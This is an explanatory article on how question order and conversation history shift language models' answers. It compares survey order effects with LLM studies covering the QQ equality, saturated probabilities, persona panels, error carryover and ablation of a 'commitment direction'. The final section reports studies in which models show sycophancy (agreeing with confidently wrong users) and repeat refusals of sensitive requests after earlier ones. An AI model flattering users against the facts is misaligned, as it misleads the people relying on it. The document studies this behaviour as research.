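# Order effects and sequencing in multi-turn conversational evaluation of language models

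## What is an order effect in a conversation with a language model?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer a user's messages. An order effect is a change in the answer to a question caused by which messages came before it or by the order of those messages. Survey researchers measured such effects in people decades before chat models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Order effects matter in practice to people who test language models, because a test that asks several questions in one conversation has to ask them in some order.

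In an invented conversation about privacy at work, a user asks, "Should an employer be allowed to read staff email?" The model answers yes, on work accounts, if staff know about it. The user then asks, "Should staff be allowed to record meetings with their manager?" The model answers yes again and adds that the same rule should apply to both sides. In a second conversation, the user asks the same two questions in reverse order. The model answers no to the recording question, because recording damages trust, and then no to the email question for the same reason. Both answers changed from yes to no, although the wording of the questions stayed the same.

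Each message in these conversations, whether from the user or the model, is a turn. The history is all the earlier turns that the model reads before it answers, and the probe is the question whose answer the evaluator scores. An experiment on order effects keeps the probe the same word for word and varies the history. Each history defines one arm of the experiment. In the cold arm, which some papers call the clean or fresh context, the probe comes with no earlier turns. The email question is cold in the first invented conversation. In the second it has two turns before it: the recording question and the model's own reply. (One such pair of conversations would prove little, since chat models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer differently on a second run.)

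### How the history reaches the model

A chat model normally keeps nothing between one request and the next. Developers send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless by default, which means the developer sends the full conversation with each request. To get a third answer, the developer's program sends the first two questions, their answers and the new question, and the model reads all of it before it generates a word. OpenAI also describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". The history can include material that a user never sees. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves to send that working back, in encrypted form, along with the visible replies.

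Both companies can also store the conversation for the developer. Anthropic has a test version of "message threads", which let a developer send only the new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. At OpenAI, a developer can send the ID of the previous response. This saves some programming, but the earlier turns still count as input, and OpenAI bills for all of them again with each request.

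Because the history is text in a request, the developer can also make it up. Anthropic points out that Claude's earlier messages do not have to come from Claude. With a fixed history, evaluators write the earlier turns in advance and show the same turns to every model. This makes the comparison clean, but it may attribute to a model replies it would never have produced. With a live history, the earlier turns include the tested model's own replies from the test, which is closer to real use. However, two models that answer the first question differently then receive the second question with different histories.

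Stored memory is the main exception to the rule that nothing persists between conversations. Since April 2025, the ChatGPT app has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as details the user asked it to save, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Earlier chats may therefore influence an answer in a new chat. Temporary chats are not a complete fix. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that users cannot change the personalisation setting after the conversation starts, and that ChatGPT may still use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes. An API request with no stored conversation attached is safer for a cold arm.

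### Carryover, position and the order of options

An earlier turn can affect a later answer through its content or simply by making the conversation longer. Carryover is the influence of one turn's content on the answer to a later one, as when the invented model extends "the same rule" from employers to staff. A position effect is a change due to how late in the conversation the probe comes, whatever the earlier turns said. If the model's answers simply grew more agreeable as a conversation went on, the email question would get a different answer even after two turns about pasta. Swapping two questions changes both content and position, since the question that moves to second place comes later and now has another question before it. A filler arm, in which harmless turns precede the probe, shows the effect of having any earlier conversation at all.

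People often also use "order effect" for the effect of the order of answer options within a single question, which is a separate matter. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that respondents tend to choose options they hear late in the list in telephone surveys, and options near the top on paper or screen. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 of Gallup's telephone experiments with two-option questions and found mostly a preference for the later option. Language models also have biases towards particular option positions and labels, which *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) treats as something to control for when measuring question-order effects. A model that favours option A will favour it even in the cold arm, where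 there is no history. But an evaluator who reshuffles the options from one arm to the next has changed the probe, and can no longer attribute a difference between the arms to the history.

### What surveys found in people

On 6 and 7 September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked half of 1,002 Americans, "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same about Al Gore, his vice-president. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the shares who said yes:

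| | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap between them | 18 points | 3 points |

Kang defines the order effect on a question as the share of yes answers when it comes second, minus the share when it comes first. For Clinton that is 57 − 50 = +7 points, and for Gore 60 − 68 = −8. With about 500 people in each half, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 3 points, so both shifts are larger than chance would usually produce. They also point in opposite directions, which a general drift towards yes (or no) in second place could not explain. (The same data served Wang and Busemeyer as a test of the QQ equality, a prediction about how often the two answers disagree in each order.)

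Survey researchers call this pattern assimilation, when the answers to two questions move closer together because of their order. In a classic case from 1947, 23% of Americans asked only about labour unions would let them contribute money to political campaigns, and 14% of those asked only about businesses would let businesses do so. When each question came second, support for unions fell to 16% and support for businesses rose to 24%. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. The second question reminds people that the two groups are rivals, and those who have just refused one feel bound to refuse the other. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) traces this explanation to Schuman and Ludwig. The shifts can be much bigger than in the Clinton poll. In 1948, 37% of Americans would admit Communist reporters to the United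 States, but 73% would do so after being asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters.

If evenhandedness causes the effect, it should appear only where respondents already favour one group over the other. Stark and colleagues repeated the 1947 experiment between 2013 and 2015 and found roughly this pattern. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, support for business contributions again rose when that question came second. It did not change detectably in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people judged the two groups about alike. Gallup's *How Question Order Affects Attitudes on Affirmative Action* reports a similar example. Support for affirmative action for women fell from 62% to 56% when the question followed one about racial minorities, and support for affirmative action for minorities rose from 45% to 53% when that question followed the one about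 women. Only white men's answers depended on the order. A whole sample's average can therefore change even when most groups in it answer the same way in either order.

Contrast is the opposite pattern, in which answers move apart. In a 1979 experiment, 61% of American respondents supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question was asked first. Only 48% did when it followed a question about abortion where the baby has a strong chance of a serious defect. Support on the birth-defect question differed by no more than about a point between the two orders.

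The cause of this effect is less clear than its status as a textbook example suggests. One explanation is subtraction, in which respondents who have just answered a question about birth defects take the second question to be about all the other reasons a woman might have. But when researchers asked people for their reasons in 1985, nobody mentioned birth defects. Another explanation is perceptual contrast, in which a middling reason seems weak next to a strong one, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Both explanations require that people consider a birth defect a much better reason. In Denmark and Norway, people rated the two reasons about equally, yet Stark and colleagues still found that support dropped by about 10 points.

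The wording also does not determine which pattern will appear. In March 1995 Gallup asked its honesty question about two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, Dole's lead was 21 points when each man came first and 31 when each came second, whereas the same format had narrowed the gap between Clinton and Gore. Two more of the polls that Wang and Busemeyer examine fit neither pattern. A 1996 poll asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. The share answering "many" or "almost all" was higher for each question when it came second, by 12 and 10 points. Either carryover or a plain position effect could explain this. In 1999 support for admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame fell for both men when they came second, but Gallup's interviewers had read out a sentence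 about each player's gambling scandal before the question about him. People asked about Jackson second had already heard about Rose's offence and answered the question about him, and the poll cannot separate the two influences.

Order effects are more common in some settings than in others. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) compared randomly assigned versions of a large American survey that placed many of the same questions in different contexts. Out of more than 400 variables in each of two years, 29 questions showed possible order effects, and Smith judged 11 or 12 of those to be real. Some had no obvious connection to the questions that preceded them. For example, people rated others as more helpful after questions about leisure than after questions about money and violence, a link most questionnaire writers would not have predicted.

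### Crossover experiments and the fresh start

Pollsters split their samples because a person can hear a question for the first time only once. Medical trials can instead use a repeated-measures design, which takes several measurements from the same person. In a crossover trial, one form of this design, each patient receives a sequence of treatments. Some might receive a drug and then a placebo, while others receive the placebo first. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, differences between people matter less and the trial needs fewer patients.

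The weakness of a crossover trial is carryover. If the drug is still in the blood when the placebo period begins, its effects are wrongly attributed to the placebo. Researchers therefore leave a washout period between treatments, and they have to know how quickly the first effect fades to make it long enough. Crossover trials don't work for treatments with permanent effects, such as cures, because a cured patient cannot go back to being ill for the second period.

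A conversation with a language model has no washout of this sort. Waiting an hour before the next question changes nothing, because each request includes the earlier turns word for word, at least until the conversation exceeds the amount of text that one request can hold. Adding a few harmless turns in between pushes the earlier material further back but doesn't remove it.

Unlike a doctor or pollster, an evaluator can start the same model afresh, because the earlier conversation does not alter the model and a new request can leave out the history. The evaluator can also copy the conversation at any turn and ask each copy something different. To find out how ten earlier turns affect five probes, the evaluator can save the ten turns and send them five times, each time with a different probe at the end, so that no probe becomes part of another's history. OpenAI supports this directly by letting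 a new branch of a conversation start from an earlier stored response. Evaluators therefore seldom have to put several probes into a single conversation, though they may do so because it is cheaper or because they are studying the sequence itself.

The percentages do not mean quite the same thing, though. The poll's 57% is the share of many people sampled who said yes. Kang notes that a study of a language model typically treats the probabilities one model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the response distribution of a single artificial respondent. A seven-point shift is therefore a net change in how many people say yes in the poll, but a change in the probability of "yes" in the model. The model's probabilities need not resemble the spread of opinion in any population.

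### Why evaluators care

Survey organisations became concerned about question order largely because of its effect on trend data. The General Social Survey rotated its questions from year to year, which changed what came before many of them, and Smith concluded that the order effects he found had distorted comparisons over time. Pew Research Center now advises keeping the context similar when repeating a question. It also randomises the order of many items, which spreads the influence of earlier questions evenly but does not remove it.

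Order effects can also distort tests of language models. Suppose a developer asks a model twenty safety questions in one conversation, and it scores 80%. For the next version of the model, somebody adds a question at the top, and the score on the original twenty drops to 74%. The new version may be worse, or the extra question may have changed the answers to everything after it, and the developer can't tell which from the two scores alone. Using the same questions in the same order for both versions removes this confusion, but a sequence can still affect one model more than another, so a different order might change their ranking. A score from a single order may therefore reflect both the model and the sequence, while most readers will think they are comparing only the models.

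## Does asking one question first change the answer to the next?

Asking one question first often changes a model's answer to the next. Researchers have found this effect in opinion, survey and personality questions, though not in every model, and some of the shifts are much larger than those pollsters find in people. Kang asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, whether each of two candidates with equivalent qualifications for a software engineering job should advance to an interview. Candidate K had a two-year gap in employment, and Candidate L had changed jobs five times in six years. The probability of a yes for K was the same in either order, but for L it was 56 percentage points lower when the question about K came first.

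### Measuring the effect for a pair of questions

Kang's order-sensitivity score for a pair of questions is the sum of the absolute values of the two order effects. The 1997 poll about Clinton and Gore scores 15 points (7 + 8), and the pair about the two job candidates scores 56. If Kang kept the signs, the poll's effects would add up to −1, and order would seem to have almost no effect. The highest possible score is 200 points, when both answers flip completely.

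Kang also looks at how often a respondent's two answers disagree, with a yes to one question and a no to the other. Under the QQ equality (short for "quantum question"), disagreement is equally common in both orders. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents rated the two men differently in one order and 22.5% in the other, although the ratings themselves moved by up to 8 points. Probability theory doesn't guarantee this match, since different people answered in each order. Yet in 2014 Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) puts the number of national experiments at 70, each with 651 to 3,006 participants.

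Wang and Busemeyer had derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics. There, measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another, so the order of the measurements matters. In the model, answering a question changes the respondent's state of mind by similar rules, though this doesn't require any quantum process in the brain. The equality follows for every pair of yes-or-no questions, with no parameters to fit to the data, so the survey results could easily have contradicted it.

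### An ordinary process with the same result

A much simpler process satisfies the equality too. Suppose that respondents sometimes just repeat their first answer when they reach the second question, and otherwise answer as if nobody had asked them anything before. When each question comes first, 80% say yes to A and 40% say yes to B. The chance of repeating is 0.3. The share saying yes to B after A is then

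0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52,

and the share saying yes to A after B is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68.

B has risen by 12 points and A has fallen by 12, for an order-sensitivity score of 24. But the rate of disagreement has not changed:

| | Yes to A, no to B | No to A, yes to B | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asked first | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056 | 0.392 |
| B asked first | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | 0.392 |

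This is because two answers can disagree only when the respondent does not repeat the first one, and the chance of not repeating is 70% in either order. Kang proves that the equality holds in this model for any yes rates and any chance of repeating. A pair of questions can therefore satisfy the equality and still have large order effects, and the answers need not come from a quantum process.

Simple repetition probably does not explain the human surveys. It predicts that the order effect grows with the gap between the two yes rates. Here, a gap of 40 points gives an effect of 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. Wang and colleagues checked a version of this prediction and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.04). The quantum account also has difficulties. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives further equations that the simplest quantum model must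 satisfy, and gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but not these equations. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, point out that people usually give the same answer when asked a question again, even with another question in between. Standard quantum models have trouble producing both this consistency and order effects.

Repetition breaks the equality if respondents repeat one answer more often than the other. If the respondents above repeat a yes half the time but a no only a tenth of the time, their two answers differ 31% of the time when A comes first and 47% when B does. A failed equality could therefore hint that a model tends to keep saying yes after a first yes, but other processes can produce the same numbers.

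### The equality in a language model

In July 2026 Kang published what appears to be the first test of the equality on a language model in a conversation of several turns. The test used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, and five were new, including the pair about job candidates. The other three repeated old survey pairs with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore, in case Qwen3-4B had memorised the polls. (The new names made a large difference to the order-sensitivity score in one pair of the three, which is too few to rule memorisation out.)

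Kang read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted answers instead of collecting answers. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the history as the model's own turn, asked the second question after it, and weighted each result by the probability of that first answer. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order. This method measures what follows an unlikely first answer as precisely as what follows a likely one, which would take very many runs with a live history.

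The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, meaning their two disagreement rates differed by more than 2 points. The Clinton and Gore pair had an order-sensitivity score of 74 points, about five times its score in the poll. Kang also checked whether the difference in disagreement rates exceeded the order-sensitivity score for any pair, which would suggest that the answers depended on context in ways one question's direct influence on the other could not explain. No pair clearly showed this.

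But part of what looked like an effect of question order came from the answer labels. In the 13 pairs based on surveys, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping which answer each letter stood for. For four pairs, the swap changed whether the equality held. For Clinton and Gore, the disagreement rate differed between the two orders by −56 points with one set of labels and +92 points with the other, so the average of +18 describes neither result. If Kang had used only one set of labels, the result would have looked like a finding about politicians.

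The probabilities were also nearly all close to 0 or 1, which is called saturation. Kang counts a pair as saturated if one option has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where the model has to answer. When the instruction was simply to answer the questions, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. A second instruction was to answer as an average adult American survey respondent would have in a given year. Of the eight pairs it applied to, seven were saturated. This instruction changed the answers substantially. For one pair, from 1979, the two answers had disagreed about equally often in both orders. Under the second instruction, they always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

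Saturation can also make the equality hold for an uninteresting reason. In another pair, when A came first, the model had a 39% probability of answering yes to both questions and a 61% probability of answering no to both. When B came first, it always answered no to both. Changing the order shifted the yes rate for each question by 39 points, but the two answers always matched in both orders, so the equality held exactly.

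### Why one model is not a sample of people

Of the 57% of respondents who called Clinton honest when asked about him second, some were sure and others could have answered either way. The question about Gore can produce a seven-point order effect by tipping a few of the unsure respondents. A saturated model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so it has no equivalent of that unsure group. If an earlier question halves the odds of a yes, a probability of 50% falls to 33%, but a probability of 99.9% falls only to 99.8%. Moderate influences on a saturated model are therefore hard to detect, and a strong enough influence reverses the answer completely, whereas the poll showed a partial shift.

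Running the same model a thousand times does not solve this, because the runs differ by chance, whereas people differ because they hold different views. Kang suggests instead combining many personas or several models, in the same proportions for both question orders. Researchers would still need to report the results for each persona or model, because opposite effects in two of them can cancel out in the total.

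Kang tested one small model and does not know why its answers were saturated. Training to follow instructions may encourage firm answers, or the model may favor certain answer letters or have strong preferences on these questions. But larger and newer models can be just as predictable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, even though 12 of those runs reversed the order of the answer options.

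### Question order in simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, usually by describing a person in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person would. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 843 people in an American survey on affordable housing. The respondents rated one proposed development an eighth of a mile from their home and another two miles away, in random order. The main measure was how much more support dropped among owners than among renters when the development was closer. This difference was 0.29 points on a four-point scale for people and 0.24 for Qwen 2.5 14B, the only model close enough to pass the equivalence test.

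With Qwen, the difference between owners and renters shifted by 0.37 points depending on which development came first, which is more than the overall difference. Since half of the simulated interviews used each order, the difference must have been about 0.43 points when the distant development came first and 0.06 when the nearby one did. The overall figure matched people well, but it averaged two figures that each matched less well. Cai and colleagues also placed ten items from the original survey and a short true-or-false quiz on housing before the two developments, which changed the gap in Qwen's support between the near and far sites by 0.29 points.

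The people in the survey showed a shift of about 0.04 points, which chance could easily produce. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the models are more sensitive to order than people are, and the human estimate is imprecise enough to allow a shift of 0.2. Question order does not always affect people's answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no order effect.

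Personas did not restore much variety either. Cai and colleagues gave the models nine personas defined by party and housing situation, and sampled their answers with some randomness. Even so, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B each gave the same answer every time for at least half of the combinations of persona and question. The variance of Qwen's answers was typically about a tenth of that among people.

Order effects can still be large with richer personas. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which Google's Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire on media use as each of 1,141 fictional Koreans, whose profiles included a life story as well as demographic details. For each persona, Gemini answered the questionnaire three times in its original order and once in a separately randomized order. The table shows the percentage of personas who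 said they used each of the four services with the largest shifts.

| | Real survey | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 69.8 | 33.4 | 60.1 |
| Subscription services | 22.9 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Generative AI | 13.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 |
| Social networks | 61.4 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

The three runs in the original order never differed by more than 2.8 points on any service, so all four shifts are larger than the ordinary variation between runs. About 32% of personas changed their answer on short-form video when the order changed, compared with 14% between two runs in the same order. Of the other four services, only metaverse use changed significantly, from 1.6% to 3.3%.

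Random order moved Gemini's answers on short-form video and social networks closer to the real survey, but moved those on subscriptions and generative AI further away. The average error fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. In the original questionnaire, the item on short-form video came straight after items on streaming services and YouTube, which may partly explain its low figure. Unlike in a conversation, Gemini answered the whole questionnaire in a single reply. Later answers in such a batch can draw on earlier ones, as *SCBO* (2026) notes, but the model has also seen every question before it answers any.

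### Personality questionnaires

Personality tests are well suited to studying order effects because they contain many similar questions in a row. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a 120-item questionnaire in one continuous conversation, asking how accurately statements such as "Love to daydream" described them. The items came in random order, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the five traits. The trait profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, most of all when the items were grouped by trait.

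All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the results are weak evidence of how current models from the same companies would behave. They are more useful when compared with another experiment, in which Sandhan and colleagues falsified the conversation history. The models normally chose option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", only two or three times in 120 items. When the researchers changed every earlier answer in the conversation to (c), the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini and Llama chose it every time. Gemini and Llama were also the models that question order affected most. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but it is what the repetition model predicts.

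Conversation history can change a model's profile even when the profile is stable across question orders. When Sandhan and colleagues compared the continuous conversation with a cold arm for each item, the profiles of the two GPT models changed more than those of Gemini and Llama. Apparently the conversation changed the GPT profiles in much the same way in every order, so comparing only the three orders would have missed the effect. The history also made most models more consistent in other respects. When the answer options were listed in different orders, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs for 45% of items in the cold arm and 91% in the continuous conversation.

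*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) used 250 random orders of two standard questionnaires with 71 items between them. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, was set to zero, so most of the variation between runs should come from the order. Larger models answered more consistently, but even above 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the standard deviation of answers to the same item was more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. That is minor for any one answer, but it could matter when comparing two models with close scores.

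Tosato and colleagues also compared runs with and without the conversation history. Keeping the history made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less consistent, though the larger group had only four models. The study tested its newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only to compare answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning increased the variation between runs. Because those runs used a temperature of 0.6, the variation combines chance with the effect of order and doesn't show how much order alone changes either model's answers.

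### Moral judgments

There is less evidence on moral questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared judgments of scenarios about men and women in several professions when the man came first and when the woman came first. Excluding variance due to other factors, order accounted for 12% of the variance in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments and 27% in GPT-4o's, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.2% in people's. The contrast may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because they measure order's share of the variance rather than how far the ratings shifted. If a model gives almost the same rating every time, even a slight shift between orders will account for much of the variance.

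Recent studies of moral dilemmas have mostly tried to cancel out or avoid order effects. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two wrongs was worse and showed every pair in both orders. Both wrongs appeared in a single prompt, so this controls for the order of options rather than the order of questions. Whether such effects are larger in models than in people is unsettled, according to the study. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) presented each dilemma in isolation and did not examine whether the answers would change in a longer sequence.

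Asking one question first may change a model's answer to the next. People tend to judge a bad deed less harshly after hearing about a worse one, and a model trained on human writing could do the same. A model that copies its earlier answers would instead judge the lesser deed more harshly after condemning the worse one. An evaluator could distinguish these effects by asking about the lesser deed at the start of one conversation and after the worse deed in another, then comparing the answers.

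## What carries an earlier turn into a later answer?

An earlier turn can influence a later answer through what the user said, what the model replied, or just by making the conversation longer. In an ordinary conversation all three change at once, so researchers separate their effects by changing one and keeping the others the same.

### User messages, model replies and length

An adding task is a good way to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy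 was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is a position effect. Adding errors lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, even though the conversation was the same length. Larger models were no less prone to this second effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

Errors also carry over in everyday use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user messages from 150 logged ChatGPT conversations. A second model, used as a judge, classified 14.3% of the answers as wrongly reusing something from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug.

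Huang and colleagues then replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. The judge no longer found any carryover in the 96 cases they retested, so length alone did not cause these errors. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the judge was looking for material from the earlier replies, which were no longer there.

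In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers improve when its earlier replies are removed. They used conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task's details over several turns, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply gave almost the same result as using it once (+0.068 and +0.069).

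In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) varied which speaker gave a wrong answer. It appeared either as a suggestion in the user's message or in an earlier reply by the model, after which the user repeated the question. With wrong answers in the history, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on programming.

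The explanation for the result depends on whether the user or the model wrote the earlier turn. A user's suggestion might be evidence about the right answer, and a model may also have learned in training to agree with users. Neither explanation applies to the model's own reply, since nobody has asked the model to be consistent. If anything, a user who repeats a question is hinting that the first answer was wrong. Training a model to resist users' opinions might therefore not reduce the influence of its own earlier answers.

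### Changing one word of the history

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of the model's own earlier answer by changing only that answer. The experiment tested 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. It asked about 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each category had six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" for activities. Six questions form 15 pairs, and running each pair in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per entity, or 3,600 in total.

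Every conversation began with a system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, which told it to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. After the first question, Armstrong wrote the model's answer instead of letting the model generate it, using Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other. The second question was the same in both versions, so the two histories differed in a single token, one of the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

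Armstrong calls the resulting shift in the second answer the coupling. It is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

coupling = log-odds of yes after a first Yes − log-odds of yes after a first No.

Suppose that the probability of a yes to the second question is 80% after a first Yes and 50% after a first No. The coupling is

ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 1.39 − 0 = 1.39.

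If the two probabilities were 99.9% and 99.6%, the coupling would also be about 1.39, because in both cases a first Yes quadruples the odds. Log-odds can therefore reveal an influence on a saturated answer even when the percentage barely changes.

Coupling measures only the part of an earlier turn's influence that depends on which answer the model gave. It compares two histories with different first answers, whereas an order effect is measured against a cold arm, in which the model has not yet answered anything. If the probability of a yes were 90% in the cold arm and 50% after either first answer, the order effect would be −40 points and the coupling would be zero.

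In Qwen3-0.6B, the second smallest model, changing the first answer moved the probability of a yes by 71 percentage points on average. In the other 21 models, the average was between 6 and 22 points. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first Yes made a second yes less likely in more than half of the pairs, the opposite of what a simple tendency to repeat answers would produce. In all three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, a first Yes made a second yes more likely in most pairs.

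Some negative couplings are reasonable, since someone who has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But the share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100% across models that all received the same questions, so question content cannot be the whole explanation. The simple repetition model that Kang analysed does not fit most of these language models either.

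### The commitment direction

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong recorded this list at the position of the first answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted the No list from the Yes list. Armstrong calls the result, which points from the No state to the Yes state, the question's commitment direction. It depends only on the first question and its answer, because the model has not yet processed the second question.

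Armstrong then measured how closely the two questions' arrows lined up in each pair. The measure is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pairs with more similar arrows tended to have more positive coupling. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B, on entities that Armstrong had not used to choose which layer to examine. Part of this correlation could arise because similar questions have similar arrows and similar answers. After Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the model's states before answering, correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained.

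A correlation does not show that the model uses the direction, so Armstrong also removed it. Armstrong first averaged the arrows over many questions to get one shared direction for each model, then replaced each state's component along that direction with a fixed average value across a band of layers, so the component no longer differed between the Yes and No conversations. No model retained more than 17% of its coupling. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

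The term "commitment" suggests a pressure to be consistent, which the experiment doesn't establish. The direction might only record that the last answer was a yes, and the rest of the network could use that record in many ways. Armstrong found that whether the answer shifts towards yes or no depends mainly on the second question. When Armstrong pushed the internal state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a fixed distance towards Yes, the answers to 96% of the questions moved towards no.

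The system prompt can matter as much as the question. When the prompt had that model answer as a survey respondent, 12% of pairs had positive coupling, compared with 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. An order effect measured under one system prompt may therefore reverse under another.

Removing the direction also had side effects. It made Gemma-2-27B much worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 23 points. Leaving the first token of the conversation untouched avoided most of this damage, but some models still changed their answers to questions asked with no earlier turns. Qwen3-1.7B switched between yes and no on 40% of these questions and Qwen3-4B on 34%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. Removing the direction is useful for studying order effects, but Armstrong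 advises against doing so in a product without testing it on the product's own tasks.

The experiment is also far from ordinary conversation. Armstrong inserted the first answers, limited each to one word, and switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models that offer it. A normal reply contains much more, such as the "same rule" principle in the invented conversation about privacy at work. That principle could influence the next answer more than the "yes" did, but a one-word answer has no room for it.

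### Does the latest turn matter most?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations with live histories. They asked three open-weight models series of questions and recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested, which was refusal, factual error or sycophancy. Sycophancy here includes both agreeing with a confident user who is wrong and failing to support an unsure user who is right. They then calculated how much more often a behaviour occurred straight after a turn that showed it than after a turn that did not. On one set of sensitive requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer.

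But Simhi and colleagues had sorted the questions so that each resembled the one before, and a model may refuse two similar requests even if it ignores the history. So they ran two further comparisons, one with the questions shuffled and one using the same question after different preceding behaviour. The table shows the difference in percentage points for each.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question |
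|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Factual error, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
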